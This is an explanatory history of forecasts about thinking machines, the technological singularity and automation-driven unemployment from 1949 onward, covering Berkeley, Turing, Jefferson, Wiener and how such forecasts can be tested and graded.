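# Predictions of a computer-driven singularity since 1949, and how they were revised

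## What a singularity claim is, and how a forecast can be tested

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that past experience no longer helps people predict what comes next. Most people who expect one think computers will bring it about. Related forecasts predict that machines will think, take over human work, and surpass the people who built them. Such predictions are about as old as the electronic computer. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains*, the first popular book on electronic computers, appeared in 1949. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived. Many of the forecasts made between those years gave dates, many of which have passed.

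The machines of the 1940s were calculators. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania showed to reporters in February 1946, weighed 30 tons and took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to land. At the University of Manchester, a small experimental machine called the "Baby" ran a program from its own electronic memory on 21 June 1948. ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951* traces how its builders enlarged it into the Manchester Mark I of 1949. EDSAC, which the University of Cambridge describes as the first computer practical for general use, followed on 6 May 1949 and executed about 650 instructions a second. Newspapers called such machines brains, partly because they did sums that the US Army had previously given to people, mostly college-educated women, whose job title was "computer". Martin adds in *ENIAC*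 (1995), a study of the headlines, that science reporters habitually explained unfamiliar devices through metaphor and drama, and that newspapers tried to outdo one another. In a November 1946 letter to *The Times*, quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), the physicist Douglas Hartree protested that the machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do. Newspapers were still using the term in June 1949, when New Zealand's *Levin Chronicle* reported the work at Manchester under the headline "Successful Experiment With Mechanical Brain".

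### The senses of "singularity"

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". One is the point when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers take the word to mean. The forecasts relevant here use three of the nine meanings: growth that mathematically reaches infinity, machines that improve machines, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails.

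In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth does so by a definite date, because its percentage rate rises with size. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the growing quantity, k is a constant and r sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Growth is exponential when r equals 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, compares two formulas, 2^t and 1/(1−t), which both equal 1 at t = 0. At t = 0.9 the exponential is about 1.9 and the hyperbola is 10; at t = 0.99 they are about 2 and 100. At t = 1 the exponential is 2 and the hyperbola has no finite value.

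Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He thinks such a formula may fit well for a while, but something outside the model must take over before the date when the formula reaches infinity. A hyperbola can turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off at a limit. Sandberg complains that the name "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume every singularity claim is about literal infinity.

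In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which does the same in turn. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the core meaning of "singularity". He distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which the designers get faster but not smarter. Suppose that machine researchers need two years of their own working time to double computing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years, so computing speed would in theory become infinite by then. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work and that the doublings never stop, and Chalmers grants that physics would stop them.

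The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the horizon sense of "singularity" famous. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) called it a point where "our models must be discarded". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the strong form of the reasoning in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. On this reasoning, you would have to play chess as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, and likewise nobody can foresee what a mind cleverer than every human would do.

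A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord and Sandberg both discuss, modelled the long history of human population on the idea that more people have more ideas and that more ideas feed more people. His equations reach infinity in finite time without including intelligent machines, and someone who thinks they fit the past well can still think the future is foreseeable. For the intelligence explosion, Ord offers the equation dA/dt = A log A. Machines that improved one another at that rate would eventually outgrow any exponential but would never reach infinity at a finite date. Their owners could still predict some outcomes, just as a spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's next move could reasonably have bet that it would win. Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence includes biological improvement of the human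 brain. Someone who expects this to happen, with results beyond present understanding, accepts the horizon claim without assuming a self-improving machine or growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

In their strong forms, the ideas contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a writer who extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines. That forecast contradicts the horizon idea, which holds that nobody can predict what happens after such machines arrive. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because machines designing hardware would by then have outpaced the old trend.

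### Human-level AI is a weaker claim

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work an ordinary adult can do. Predicting that such a machine will arrive is a weaker claim than any of the three above, but readers often take it as a forecast of those as well. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Getting from AI to AI++ requires two further premises, and each needs its own defence.

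In 2016 Walsh, a computer scientist, expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable. One of his reasons is diminishing returns. If a machine's successive improvements add a half, a quarter, then an eighth of its original ability, and so on, it can improve itself forever without ever doubling that ability. Sandberg describes a simpler case, in which machine ability passes the human level while rising at a constant rate.

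Whether someone counts as predicting a singularity can depend on how the term is defined. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a "weak singularity" as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and a "strong singularity" as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. In a single article, Walsh predicted a singularity by the weak definition but argued against one by his own, which requires exponential self-improvement.

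### Four types of prediction

Predictions about the future don't always include a date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, count anything that narrows what we expect to happen as a prediction, and sort predictions about AI into four types. The first example below refers to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

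| Type | Form | An example from Armstrong and Sotala |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | This will happen by that date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If these conditions hold, this will follow | If human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment |
| Plans | If someone does this, it will work | Engineers who scan a person's brain and run a simulation of it will have built an AI |
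| Issues and metastatements | There is this obstacle, or this general truth about the field | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge |

The passing of a date can test a timeline, but very little else. A scenario can be tested only once its condition is met, so the prediction about mass unemployment cannot fail in a world without cheap human-level AI. A plan can be tested only when somebody tries it, and even then a failure may be the fault of the people who tried. A single counterexample can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but no amount of waiting can prove the claim.

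Writers on the singularity often mix these types of claim. Good's 1965 paper contains a scenario (if there is an ultraintelligent machine, there will be an intelligence explosion) and a timeline (there will probably be such a machine within the twentieth century). Only the timeline could be settled by waiting until 2000.

### What makes a forecast testable

A dated forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated date, so someone can later check whether it was right. Its horizon is the number of years from the forecast to that date, and this differs from Vinge's horizon of prediction. A fully testable forecast has a defined event, a date and a stated confidence.

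Most of the difficulty in testing a forecast comes from defining the event. Armstrong and Sotala say that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs no rewording. That seems generous, because a five-minute chat with a bored judge and a two-hour examination by an expert are very different tests, and a machine might pass the first many years before the second. Armstrong and Sotala are warier of a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, because readers have to study the paper to find out what would count as one.

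A forecast's date can be ambiguous. Vinge's 1993 abstract predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid "relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is 12 to 37 years after the paper. Calendar years are an improvement, because readers of a reprint could count "within thirty years" from the wrong date. But the paper now has two deadlines, one that passed in 2023 and another in 2030 that is still open.

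"Surprised" is a weak statement of confidence because it gives no number. Chalmers did better in 2010, when he put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. One miss proves little against a forecast stated as a probability, since an event with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen four times in ten. Testing such forecasts requires collecting many of them and checking whether events given 60 per cent happen about 60 per cent of the time. That match is called calibration, and a person who makes only one prediction in a lifetime provides too little data to measure it.

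Exceptions can also make a forecast untestable if the forecaster doesn't list them beforehand. Chalmers qualifies his argument with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He notes that if anything that stopped a singularity counted as a defeater, his conclusion would be nearly empty.

Suppose a writer in 1950 had declared that machines would soon be able to think. No later event could have shown him wrong. A testable forecast might give a 70 per cent probability that, by 31 December 1980, a computer would hold a ten-minute typed conversation with each of fifty randomly chosen adults and at least twenty-five of them would take it for a person. Anyone could have scored that forecast on 1 January 1981.

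The rewritten claim omits much of the original. Thinking includes proving theorems and planning a journey, but the new version covers only conversation, so a brilliant mathematical machine that could not converse would fail, and a shallow one with a few good tricks might pass. The new version also leaves out inner experience. In a June 1949 lecture on whether a machine could equal a brain, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that it write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", which no transcript can show. Chalmers deals with this difficulty by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because he argues that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The writer of the original claim might also object that he never meant 1980 by "soon".

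Armstrong and Sotala accept that forecasters may reject someone else's testable version of their claims. They advise looking for the most reasonable testable reading, rather than a weak one for a friend's claim or an extravagant one for an opponent's. They also warn that the testable part of a claim is often small. For example, a program could still beat every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet, even though a mathematical result shows that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance.

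A missed date shows that the date was wrong, but the event may still come. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, remained possible after his deadline passed at the end of 2000. The miss also counts against the reasoning behind the date, so a forecaster who keeps that reasoning and moves the date should explain what went wrong. Sceptics' forecasts should be judged the same way. The claim that a singularity will never happen can be refuted but not confirmed, and the reverse is true of the claim that it will happen some day, so neither deserves credit while the question stays open. Chalmers also wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, a cautious forecast that readers can check in 2040, or sooner if such AI arrives before then.

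A forecast should be judged separately from the hope or fear attached to it. Walsh observes that optimists and pessimists about AI often appeal to the same idea, a point at which machine intelligence begins runaway growth. He quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full AI might redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and end the human race. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results of an intelligence explosion. If an optimist and a pessimist both expect that explosion by 2045 and it does not happen, they have made the same mistake.

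## The claim that machines think

Edmund Berkeley was an American actuary who worked for ten months in 1945 and 1946 at Howard Aiken's computing laboratory at Harvard. In his book, he told general readers that the machines of the 1940s could already think. Most of his forecasts rested on that claim.

Berkeley (1949), in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, began by admitting that nobody knew how a brain adds 2 and 3. He therefore defined thinking by the behaviour people call thinking, and gave examples. A person who adds 12 and 8 is thinking. So is a walker who reads a signpost at a fork and picks a road, and so is someone who uses a map to find 305 Main Street in Kalamazoo. He then matched each person with a machine. Harvard's calculator added two 23-digit numbers in three-tenths of a second. A Bell Laboratories machine at Aberdeen, Maryland, could check whether a number was bigger than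 3 and choose its next process accordingly. It could also store the map as a list of city blocks and search the list for the address. "A machine, therefore, can think," he concluded. The argument has two premises:

1. Calculating, choosing, and storing information and referring to it are thinking.
2. Machines do all of these.

If the first premise means that each activity is a piece of thinking, the conclusion follows but claims very little. Berkeley's first example of a machine that adds is an ordinary desk adding machine, and by the same standard a thermostat makes choices. His second chapter settles the question by defining thinking as "computing, reasoning, and other handling of information". He also says that we would credit a dog or a horse with thought if it could add and tell us the answer. We probably would, but mainly because the animal would have to understand what we were asking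 and could presumably do much else. We can't infer either of those things from an adding machine's ability to add.

The second premise holds for arithmetic but is doubtful for the map. A person with a map has to recognise the streets and work out how the numbering runs, but somebody has already done that work for the machine and typed out the results as a list.

Berkeley conceded that no machine so far could think intuitively, make bright guesses, determine all its own instructions, or perceive and interpret complex situations outside itself, all of which a fox could do. He claimed only that machines in 1949 did some kinds of thinking, and forecast that they would one day do "most, if not all" of the rest. He gave no date. By 2026 AI models interpret photographs, make guesses and write their own programs, so the forecast has largely come true. People still set the models their tasks, so it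 is debatable whether a model determines "all its own instructions".

### What the machines might do, and who would control them

Several of the devices that Berkeley expected in chapter 11 depend on recognising patterns, and he explained how that might work. A machine would compare what its instruments observed with shapes in its memory and adjust the instruments to improve the match. Once the match was good enough, it would switch to a second program that read the marks. In his simplest case, fifteen light-sensitive tubes watch a grid five squares high and three wide. The tube over the middle of the top row can tell an A from an H, because only the A has ink there. He thought such a machine was feasible because wartime engineers had already built radar-controlled guns that brought two spots on a screen together, and codebreaking machines that picked out meaningful patterns from random ones.

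Berkeley discussed the dangers in Chapter 12, where he retold *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill every human being except one. He doubted that machines would become dangerous of their own free will, and worried more about antisocial people gaining control of them. His other fear was unemployment, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener was also warning about in 1949.

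If people were reasonable, Berkeley thought, private owners would run most robot machines under public regulation, and the Department of Defense would control guided missiles. An international agency would inspect both the factories that could make such weapons and the problems that scientists were solving on giant brains. But he did not think people were reasonable. He expected ignorance to decline, but thought prejudice and narrow loyalties would be harder to overcome. He could think of no existing organisation with the strength and vision for the job, so he called for a new public body to study the machines, advise on them and exercise some control. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, this proposal is a plan rather than a timeline.

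### Berkeley marks his own forecasts

In 1980 the editor of the newsletter *The Actuary* persuaded Berkeley to report how the predictions in chapter 11 had turned out. In *Computers*, Berkeley (1980) graded twelve devices, marking eight as done, one as largely done, one as partly done, one as beginning and one as not yet done. Chapter 11 had given no dates, so his grades recorded only whether each device existed by 1980. The table compares his grades with those that a strict reading of the 1949 text supports.

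| Device | What the 1949 text promised | Berkeley's grade, 1980 | Strict grade, 1980 | Strict grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address book | Addresses envelopes from magnetic tape | Done | Done | Done |
| Library | Finds books; later supplies any page; later sends programs to a cooking machine at home | Done | First stage only | First stage done, the rest partly |
| Translator | Translates from one language to any other and pronounces the result | Done | Partly done | Done for widely spoken languages |
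| Typist | Reads print, later handwriting, and types it out | Largely done | Print only | Done |
| Stenographer | Types what it hears | Beginning | Beginning | Done |
| Recognizer | Finds patterns in sights and sounds; reads dead languages | Several elements done, but not most | The same | Largely done |
| Controls | Run other machines, from tractors to whole factories | Done | Partly done | Largely done |
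| Weather brain | Forecasts the country's weather; later helps to control it | Not yet done | Forecasting done, control not | The same |
| Psychological testing | Works out what test scores predict | Done | Done | Done |
| Psychological trainer | Helps physicians to treat neurosis | Done | Beginning | Done |
| Production | Schedules a factory's orders, workers and equipment | Done | Done | Done |
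| Modelling | Answers economic questions by calculation instead of argument | Done | Partly done | Partly done |

In 1980 Berkeley gave eight full marks where a strict marker would have given three. His most lenient grade was for the translator. As evidence he named the World Translation Company of Canada. Commercial machine translation did exist, and a Canadian system called METEO had been translating weather bulletins from English into French since 1977, but that falls far short of translating any language into any other. Berkeley's own article also counts against the grade. In it he announced that he and his associates had recently found ways to translate "with due regard for meaning", within contexts of about ten to a thousand words, which would hardly have been news if the translator had been finished. By 2026 free services translate and pronounce more than a hundred languages, though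 they do worse with the smaller ones.

In two cases Berkeley graded a different device from the one he had predicted. He said the modern name for the automatic typist was "word processor", but a word processor can't read print, so a person has to type the words into it. His grade was still about right, since separate machines for reading print were on sale by 1980. The mismatch was worse for the psychological trainer, which he described in 1949 as a machine that would show films to a neurotic patient and ask questions written by physicians. The patient would answer by pressing buttons marked "Yes", "No" or "It depends", and the machine would return to any subject on which the answers conflicted. In 1980 he marked it done because of computer-assisted instruction, which is teaching rather than therapy. Computer programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy came later and were a closer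 match. The body that advises England's health service on treatments recommended two of them in 2006.

He judged the weather brain too harshly. It was meant to collect observations from a thousand stations at 8 a.m., calculate for half an hour, and deliver a forecast to every newspaper office and airport by 8.50. American forecasters had used computer forecasts routinely since 1955, and in 1979 a European centre began making daily forecasts for several days ahead. Only the second stage, in which people would use the machine's advice to turn away hailstorms and partly steer hurricanes, was and is still missing.

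The stenographer Berkeley imagined now runs on any phone, but it works differently. His design used a memory of about forty English sounds and a set of spelling rules, while present systems learn from many recordings with transcripts. His recognizer was also supposed to read dead languages such as Minoan. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, one of the scripts then known as Minoan, in 1952 without a computer. As for modelling, economists had plenty of models by 1980, but Berkeley had said that calculation would "solve definitely" such problems as how much industry must pay in wages for consumers to buy back what it produces. Economists still argue about such questions.

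His best forecast comes at the end of Chapter 11, which describes "a small pocket instrument that we carry around with us". Its owner would talk to it, and it would store information and give advice. The smartphone fits this description well. His table does not include the forecast. In 1980 he quoted the passage without grading it, and admitted that he had not foreseen the silicon chip.

The article closes with three new forecasts, again without dates. The first was that more than half of human programming would vanish as computers took over. Berkeley's evidence was DJINNI, a system that turned seven lines of English instructions into 67 lines of the business programming language COBOL. By 2026 AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast has come true there if it refers to the share of code people write, but it has failed if it refers to the total amount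 of programming people do, because the profession is far larger than it was in 1980.

The second forecast was that computers would perform "every defined intellectual operation" faster, better and more reliably than people. If "defined" means having an exact written procedure, this was already close to true in 1980. If it covers any task that a person can describe, "every" is still too strong in 2026, since AI models make mistakes that a careful person would catch. The third was that all the language of thought would become "calculable like mathematics". Language models calculate with words, but their calculations don't prove a conclusion as a mathematical derivation does. Berkeley didn't say which kind of calculation he meant, so this forecast can't be graded.

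### Jefferson against Turing

In Britain the dispute was over whether it made sense to say that a machine thinks. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson set out his case in the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, which the *British Medical Journal* printed later that month as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He required the machine to write a sonnet, know that it had written it, and feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused. He said that talk of thinking valves was enough to make one "despair of language".

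*The Times* covered the oration, and a reporter asked the mathematician Alan Turing for a reply. Turing was then deputy director of the computing laboratory at Manchester University, where Jefferson was also a professor. In *a shadow and a foretaste*, McCarty (2021) quotes his answer as it appeared on 11 June. Turing said that it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities, but he saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not rule out sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would be the best audience for a machine's poem.

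Jefferson later recalled Turing making bolder claims. In a 1960 postscript, which Garrison, Morton and Norman reproduce in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, he wrote that Turing had been sure a machine would "soon" write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy, and had believed that computers had "all but solved" the problem of mind and brain. Turing's statement in *The Times* contains neither claim, and the only timescale it gives is "years".

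The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* notes that Turing told *The Times* that research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself, though this was not part of the laboratory's official purpose. On 27 October the university's professor of philosophy, Dorothy Emmet, brought people together to discuss his claims. According to Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine*, they included the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, the zoologist J. Z. Young and Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project. The speakers often wandered from the point, and one asked whether mathematicians were human beings. Five pages of minutes survive, and the words "neural networks" appear on the third.

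The blog post *Manchester minds and MIT ones* suggests that one participant's obtuseness may have provoked Turing to write his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which introduced the Turing test. Gonçalves (2022), in *Can machines think?*, interprets Turing's paper as a reply to Jefferson, Polanyi and Douglas Hartree, the physicist who had protested in *The Times* in 1946. The evidence is direct for Jefferson and Hartree, since Turing's paper quotes both.

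Hartree had revived Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that the calculating engine Charles Babbage had designed could originate nothing and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing accepted that this described how people had used computers so far. But a program could alter its own instructions, so a machine might learn from experience. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Newman gave the example of a computer that tries random moves in a chess problem. When it finds the winning move, it replaces the instruction "choose at random" with an instruction to play that move, and the next time it plays the move at once. The programmer need not have known the solution. Hartree had granted in 1949 that engineers might one day build equipment that could think for itself.

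Turing answered Jefferson differently. He argued that if only feeling oneself think can prove thought, nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and people politely assume that everybody does. He then imagined an oral examination on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

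Turing's reply works against anyone who thinks that machines can only parrot words, but it does not address Jefferson's demand that the poem come from feeling. AI models can now pass an examination like Turing's, but that has not settled whether they feel anything.

### Turing's changing dates

Turing first gave a public date for a prediction in November 1946. According to Gonçalves, he told *The Daily Telegraph* that asking the machine a question would become as easy as asking a person, "possibly in 30 years", which meant 1976. The forecast was about 20 years too early if the search engines of the late 1990s count as fulfilling it, and 46 years too early if the first system to do so was ChatGPT in 2022.

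Turing's 1950 forecast was much more exact. He wrote that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game, his name for the test. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly. His unit of storage was the binary digit, so 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester machine. Copeland (2004), who reprints the 1950 paper in *The Essential Turing*, complains that people often misquote it as a prediction of machines indistinguishable from human beings by 2000. Such machines would fool the interrogator 50 per cent of the time, while Turing predicted at least 30 per cent. Some commentators have also reversed the percentage and claimed he predicted that machines would fool people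 70 per cent of the time.

In the 1952 discussion, Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say", which puts the event no earlier than 2052. He was describing a harder test than in 1950, so the date does not simply reflect a loss of confidence. In the 1950 test, one interrogator questioned a machine and a person side by side for five minutes, and the machine needed to fool the interrogator only three times in ten. In the 1952 version, a jury questioned a mix of people and machines one at a time, with no stated time limit, and a machine had to fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury.

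Copeland points out that judging candidates one at a time also puts the machine at a disadvantage, because jurors who are determined not to be fooled label people as machines. At a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human.

The 1952 discussion also included a forecast by Newman, who thought it most unlikely that engineers could ever make computers more than "a thousand or two times" faster. The Manchester machine took about a thousandth of a second to do an addition, and the fastest computer of 1964 exceeded his limit. But the task he was discussing, analysing every possible game of chess, is still far beyond any computer.

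### When a machine met the 1950 threshold

No program was known to have met Turing's threshold by 2000. In June 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman nominally met it by persuading a third of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its gaps in knowledge and its poor English.

Much better evidence came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They registered their plan in advance and recruited 284 students and online workers. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, as in Turing's 1950 version, and then decided which was the person. Some of the models were prompted to adopt a "persona", that of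 a shy young person who knew internet slang.

| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), without persona | 21% | 79% |

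The first four rows meet Turing's threshold. With the persona, GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the real people it competed against. The threshold was low enough that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within seven percentage points of it. Turing's date was therefore too early by 14 years if Goostman counts, and by up to 25 if it does not. His storage figure was less accurate, since LLaMa's 405 billion adjustable numbers, at the usual 16 binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times the space he allowed.

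Turing's 1952 estimate of at least 100 years now looks too cautious. Newman had asked when a machine would stand "any chance", and GPT-4.5 did much better than that in 2025. But its conversations lasted only five minutes, and a jury with a whole afternoon might still have identified it as a machine.

Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2000 people did say that a slow computer was "thinking", but anyone who meant it seriously could still expect to be contradicted. Newman made a similar mistake in 1952, when he said that everyone would agree a machine had begun to think if it could solve, by the sudden "pounce on an idea" that mathematicians experience, mathematical problems for which no method was known. By 2026 AI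 models had solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but people still disagreed about whether the models think.

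## The claim that machines will end human work

An employer can replace a worker with a machine without settling whether the machine thinks. The machine only has to do the job well enough for less money. Forecasts that machines will end paid work usually rest on three premises:

1. Machines will be able to do every task that people do for pay.
2. They will do those tasks more cheaply.
3. New tasks for people will not appear fast enough to replace the lost ones.

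The forecasters conclude that most people will lose their paid work. If the first premise is literally true, the third adds little, because machines could do the new tasks too. But most forecasters have claimed only that machines will take over most existing jobs, so their argument depends on the third premise.

Hopeful forecasters, who expect leisure and plenty, accept the same premises. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people would no longer need to work once machines could design better machines (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). This would be good only for people with some other income. If a factory that employed a hundred people needs only two to make as much as before, the other ninety-eight can retire on its profits if they own it, but otherwise they have lost their jobs.

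### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned the head of the car workers' union about automatic factories in a letter dated 13 August 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener 1949). He wrote that a leading industrial corporation had asked him about automatic control. The method was to connect a small, cheap, fast computer to photoelectric cells and thermometers, use its output to turn the shafts that drove the machinery, and feed the positions of the shafts back into the computer. Manufacturers could mass-produce the device, and engineers could program it for each plant. Wiener thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and he turned the company down.

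He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. If a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers, large-scale unemployment might come within two years. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he reasoned that the machines would be cheaper than the absent workers and would still be doing their work after the war.

Wiener proposed two policies to Reuther and promised to support either. The union could help produce the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* records that his approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted.

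His warning to the general public also went unpublished. In 1949 *The New York Times* invited him to describe the "ultimate machine age". According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor rejected two drafts, then asked for the first again so that he could combine them. Wiener declined. A researcher found the essay in the university's archives in 2012, and the *Times* reporter John Markoff quoted its prediction that the new machines could make a routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price".

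By 1950 Wiener was also describing a hopeful outcome. In a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* report reprinted on the website Afflictor, he said that people who used the machines wisely might gain the leisure needed for culture. But he said that if the country misused them, the depression of the 1930s would look like a "pleasant joke".

The crisis he predicted had not come by 1969, when his twenty-year forecast ended and American unemployment averaged 3.5 per cent. His wartime forecast is harder to judge. Unemployment fell to 2.9 per cent in 1953, during the Korean War, but that war never forced industry to replace its workers, and he had mainly been thinking of a war with the Soviet Union.

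Wiener also misjudged which workers were in most danger. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought varied crops, weather and ground gave farm workers some protection. But the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, while American factories kept adding jobs until 1979. Most of the farm job losses were due to tractors, harvesters and chemicals, which didn't need computers.

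Besides his concern about who owned the machines, Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine could act faster than its owner could understand its actions. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The IBM researcher Arthur Samuel replied that a machine had no will and that nothing came out of it "which has not been put in". This hardly addresses the bottle factory example, in which the owner's own instruction causes the bankruptcy.

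### The automation debate of the 1960s

American unemployment did not return to its 1953 level after the Korean War, and by the early 1960s many people blamed automation. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of more than thirty academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The three revolutions of its title were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning production by self-regulating machines controlled by computers.

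The committee noted that a wage both pays for work and gives the worker the means to buy what the economy produces. A worker who loses a job to a machine buys less, so firms sell less and dismiss more workers. The economy could therefore have idle factories, idle workers and poverty all at once. The committee wrote that "wealth produced by machines rather than by men is still wealth." It wanted the government to break the link between jobs and income by giving every family an adequate income as a right.

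In the memorandum, the committee expected "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years if cybernation spread to services. It also did not expect unemployment among Black Americans to drop substantially. Between 1964 and 1969 private employers added nearly ten million jobs, and unemployment among non-white workers fell from almost 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson of IBM. The commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission meant that machines displace particular workers, while total spending determines how many people have jobs.

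To support this, the commission calculated that if output per hour rises by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, the economy must grow by 4.7 per cent a year to employ everyone, or slightly less if people work shorter hours. From 1953 to 1960 it grew by only 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment rose, although the labour force was then growing more slowly. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by about 4.5 per cent a year and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent. The commission blamed the earlier unemployment on passive government policy.

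One of the memorandum's signatories had already objected, in *Automation and the State* in Commentary, that growth of as much as 6 per cent was producing no jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission's figures for 1965 suggest otherwise. After the tax cut of 1964, unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent in a year, while among college graduates it barely changed. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best, so the people at the back get work only when demand is strong.

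Military spending makes this evidence less clear. The Ad Hoc Committee had claimed that unemployment would be several times higher if military and space budgets did not absorb a tenth of national output, and the commission acknowledged that the Vietnam War was helping to create jobs. The year 2000 is a better test, because defence then took only about 3 per cent of output and computers were widespread. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent, the same as when the commission reported.

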